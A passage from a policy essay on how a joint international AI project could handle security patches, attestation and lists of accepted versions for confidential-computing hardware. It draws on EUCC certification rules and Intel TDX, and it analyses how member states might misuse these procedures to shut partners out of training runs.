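If a newly discovered flaw has no critical effects but fixing it requires a major change, the manufacturer has to go through the slower, ordinary review. This is reasonable, because a moderate flaw may not justify the risk of a hurried patch. But it gives a manufacturer in a hurry a reason to call a flaw critical, and the annex requires a "confirmed" vulnerability without specifying who has to confirm it.

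If the certification body is dissatisfied, it can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. The certification body must withdraw the certificate if the product has an exploitable vulnerability that nobody can fix. Neither suspension nor withdrawal switches off products that customers already own.

### How a member could shut its partners out

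EUCC's advance approval speeds up the release of a fix but does not make anybody install it. TCB recovery identifies machines that lack the fix but does not help several governments agree on one. A joint project would need to approve fixes quickly and identify machines that lack them, and each procedure could give a member a way to harm its partners.

Whoever controls the list of accepted versions could use it to exclude others, even when a patch fixes a real flaw. Suppose that, under Forethought's plan, an American chipmaker finds a flaw in September and gives the patch to American sites first, which finish installing it in February. The United States then discloses the flaw and asks the members to reject the old version immediately. Its partners need four months to test and install the patch, so until June every accepted machine would be in the United States. The partners could avoid a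 shutdown only by continuing to trust machines with a publicly known flaw.

To prevent this, all hosts should receive the patch on the same day, and the deadline should depend on when the last host received it. In the meantime, the members could switch off the affected function everywhere. Same-day delivery might not be possible if the project used commercial processors, since the maker would decide whom to tell first and might be under pressure from its own government. The members could at least vote before adopting each new version of the maker's reference data, so that a mistake like Intel's in 2025 would not automatically disable their machines.

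Members could also set their own standards for whether a machine is up to date, as Intel allows each customer to do. In a project where six of nine members must help decrypt the weights, four members with a stricter standard could stop every machine they considered out of date from getting the key. A common list of accepted versions would prevent this if changing it took a joint vote. The list should cover the enforcement software as well as the processors, and FlexHEG's minimum-version licences are one way to enforce it on chips.

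A member might also target older equipment. If Japan had bought its chips two years before everyone else, a proposal to reject that generation could pass as routine maintenance while removing Japan's whole share of the computing power. A time limit on each rejection, like the 42 days for a suspended certificate, would eventually let Japan's chips back in, but possibly with the flaw unfixed.

Advance approval is open to a different abuse. The EUCC's critical route relies on the manufacturer normally wanting its own product to be secure. In a joint project, the member that wrote the patch could present a rule change as a critical fix and install it before the review. As with later ratification by vote, the deception might be discovered too late. The members should therefore not allow anyone to install new enforcement code before it has been reviewed.

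The second kind of patch in the EUCC, a minor change defined in advance, would be safer to copy. The list of forbidden requests and the emergency cut in the limit on training runs, both suggested earlier, would fit this category. New code would still need the usual signatures, but the members could settle most of the procedure early, including the reviewers, the tests and the order in which sites install a patch. In an emergency, they would then have to judge only the patch.

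The limits on what the certification body passes on are also worth copying in the staged warnings proposed earlier for a joint project. The body tells the national authority what a flaw affects and how the product must change, but not how to exploit the flaw. The authority then shares the relevant information with its counterparts in other countries and with ENISA.

### What happens to a training run

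Training a frontier model can take months, so a patch will often arrive in the middle of a run. The disruption depends on which part has the flaw. According to Intel's guidance on TCB recovery, operators can install some TDX fixes while virtual machines keep running if their control software supports it; if not, they must restart the computer. Other fixes require a new BIOS and a full restart. For one class of update, all virtual machines on the computer are lost.

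A well-prepared training run can survive a sudden stop because it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data needed to resume. If 100,000 chips save a checkpoint every three hours and each chip costs $2 an hour (both assumed figures), a stop wastes at most about $600,000 of computing, plus the time it takes to restart. The problem is worse if the project encrypts its checkpoints and releases the key only to approved software. The members must then make sure that the patched software can open checkpoints saved under the old version, or they could lose the whole run.

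Rejecting a version does not stop a run already under way unless the machine is checked again. Swidowski and colleagues point out that TDX has no way to tell a virtual machine to request a new attestation after the hardware's software has changed. A run that passed its check on the first day could therefore continue for months on a version that every member had since rejected. The project could require a fresh attestation at each checkpoint and release the key for the next few hours only to machines running accepted versions. A flawed machine would then stop at a checkpoint, with its progress saved, but whoever controlled the list of accepted versions could also end a partner's run within hours.

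Cloud companies can avoid many interruptions through live migration, which moves a protected virtual machine to another computer while it runs. This would let a host patch its machines a few at a time. But live migration also made TDX more complicated. Together with another new feature, it added almost 35,000 lines of code, and the most serious of the five flaws affected only systems that used live migration. Google had never switched it on, and customers could confirm this from the attestation.

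Swidowski and colleagues recommend that operators be able to disable any unused feature across the whole machine, and that attestation show that it is disabled. Without this option, customers have no defence until a patch arrives. In a joint project, it could let members verify within hours that a dangerous function was off at every site, while engineers were still writing the patch.
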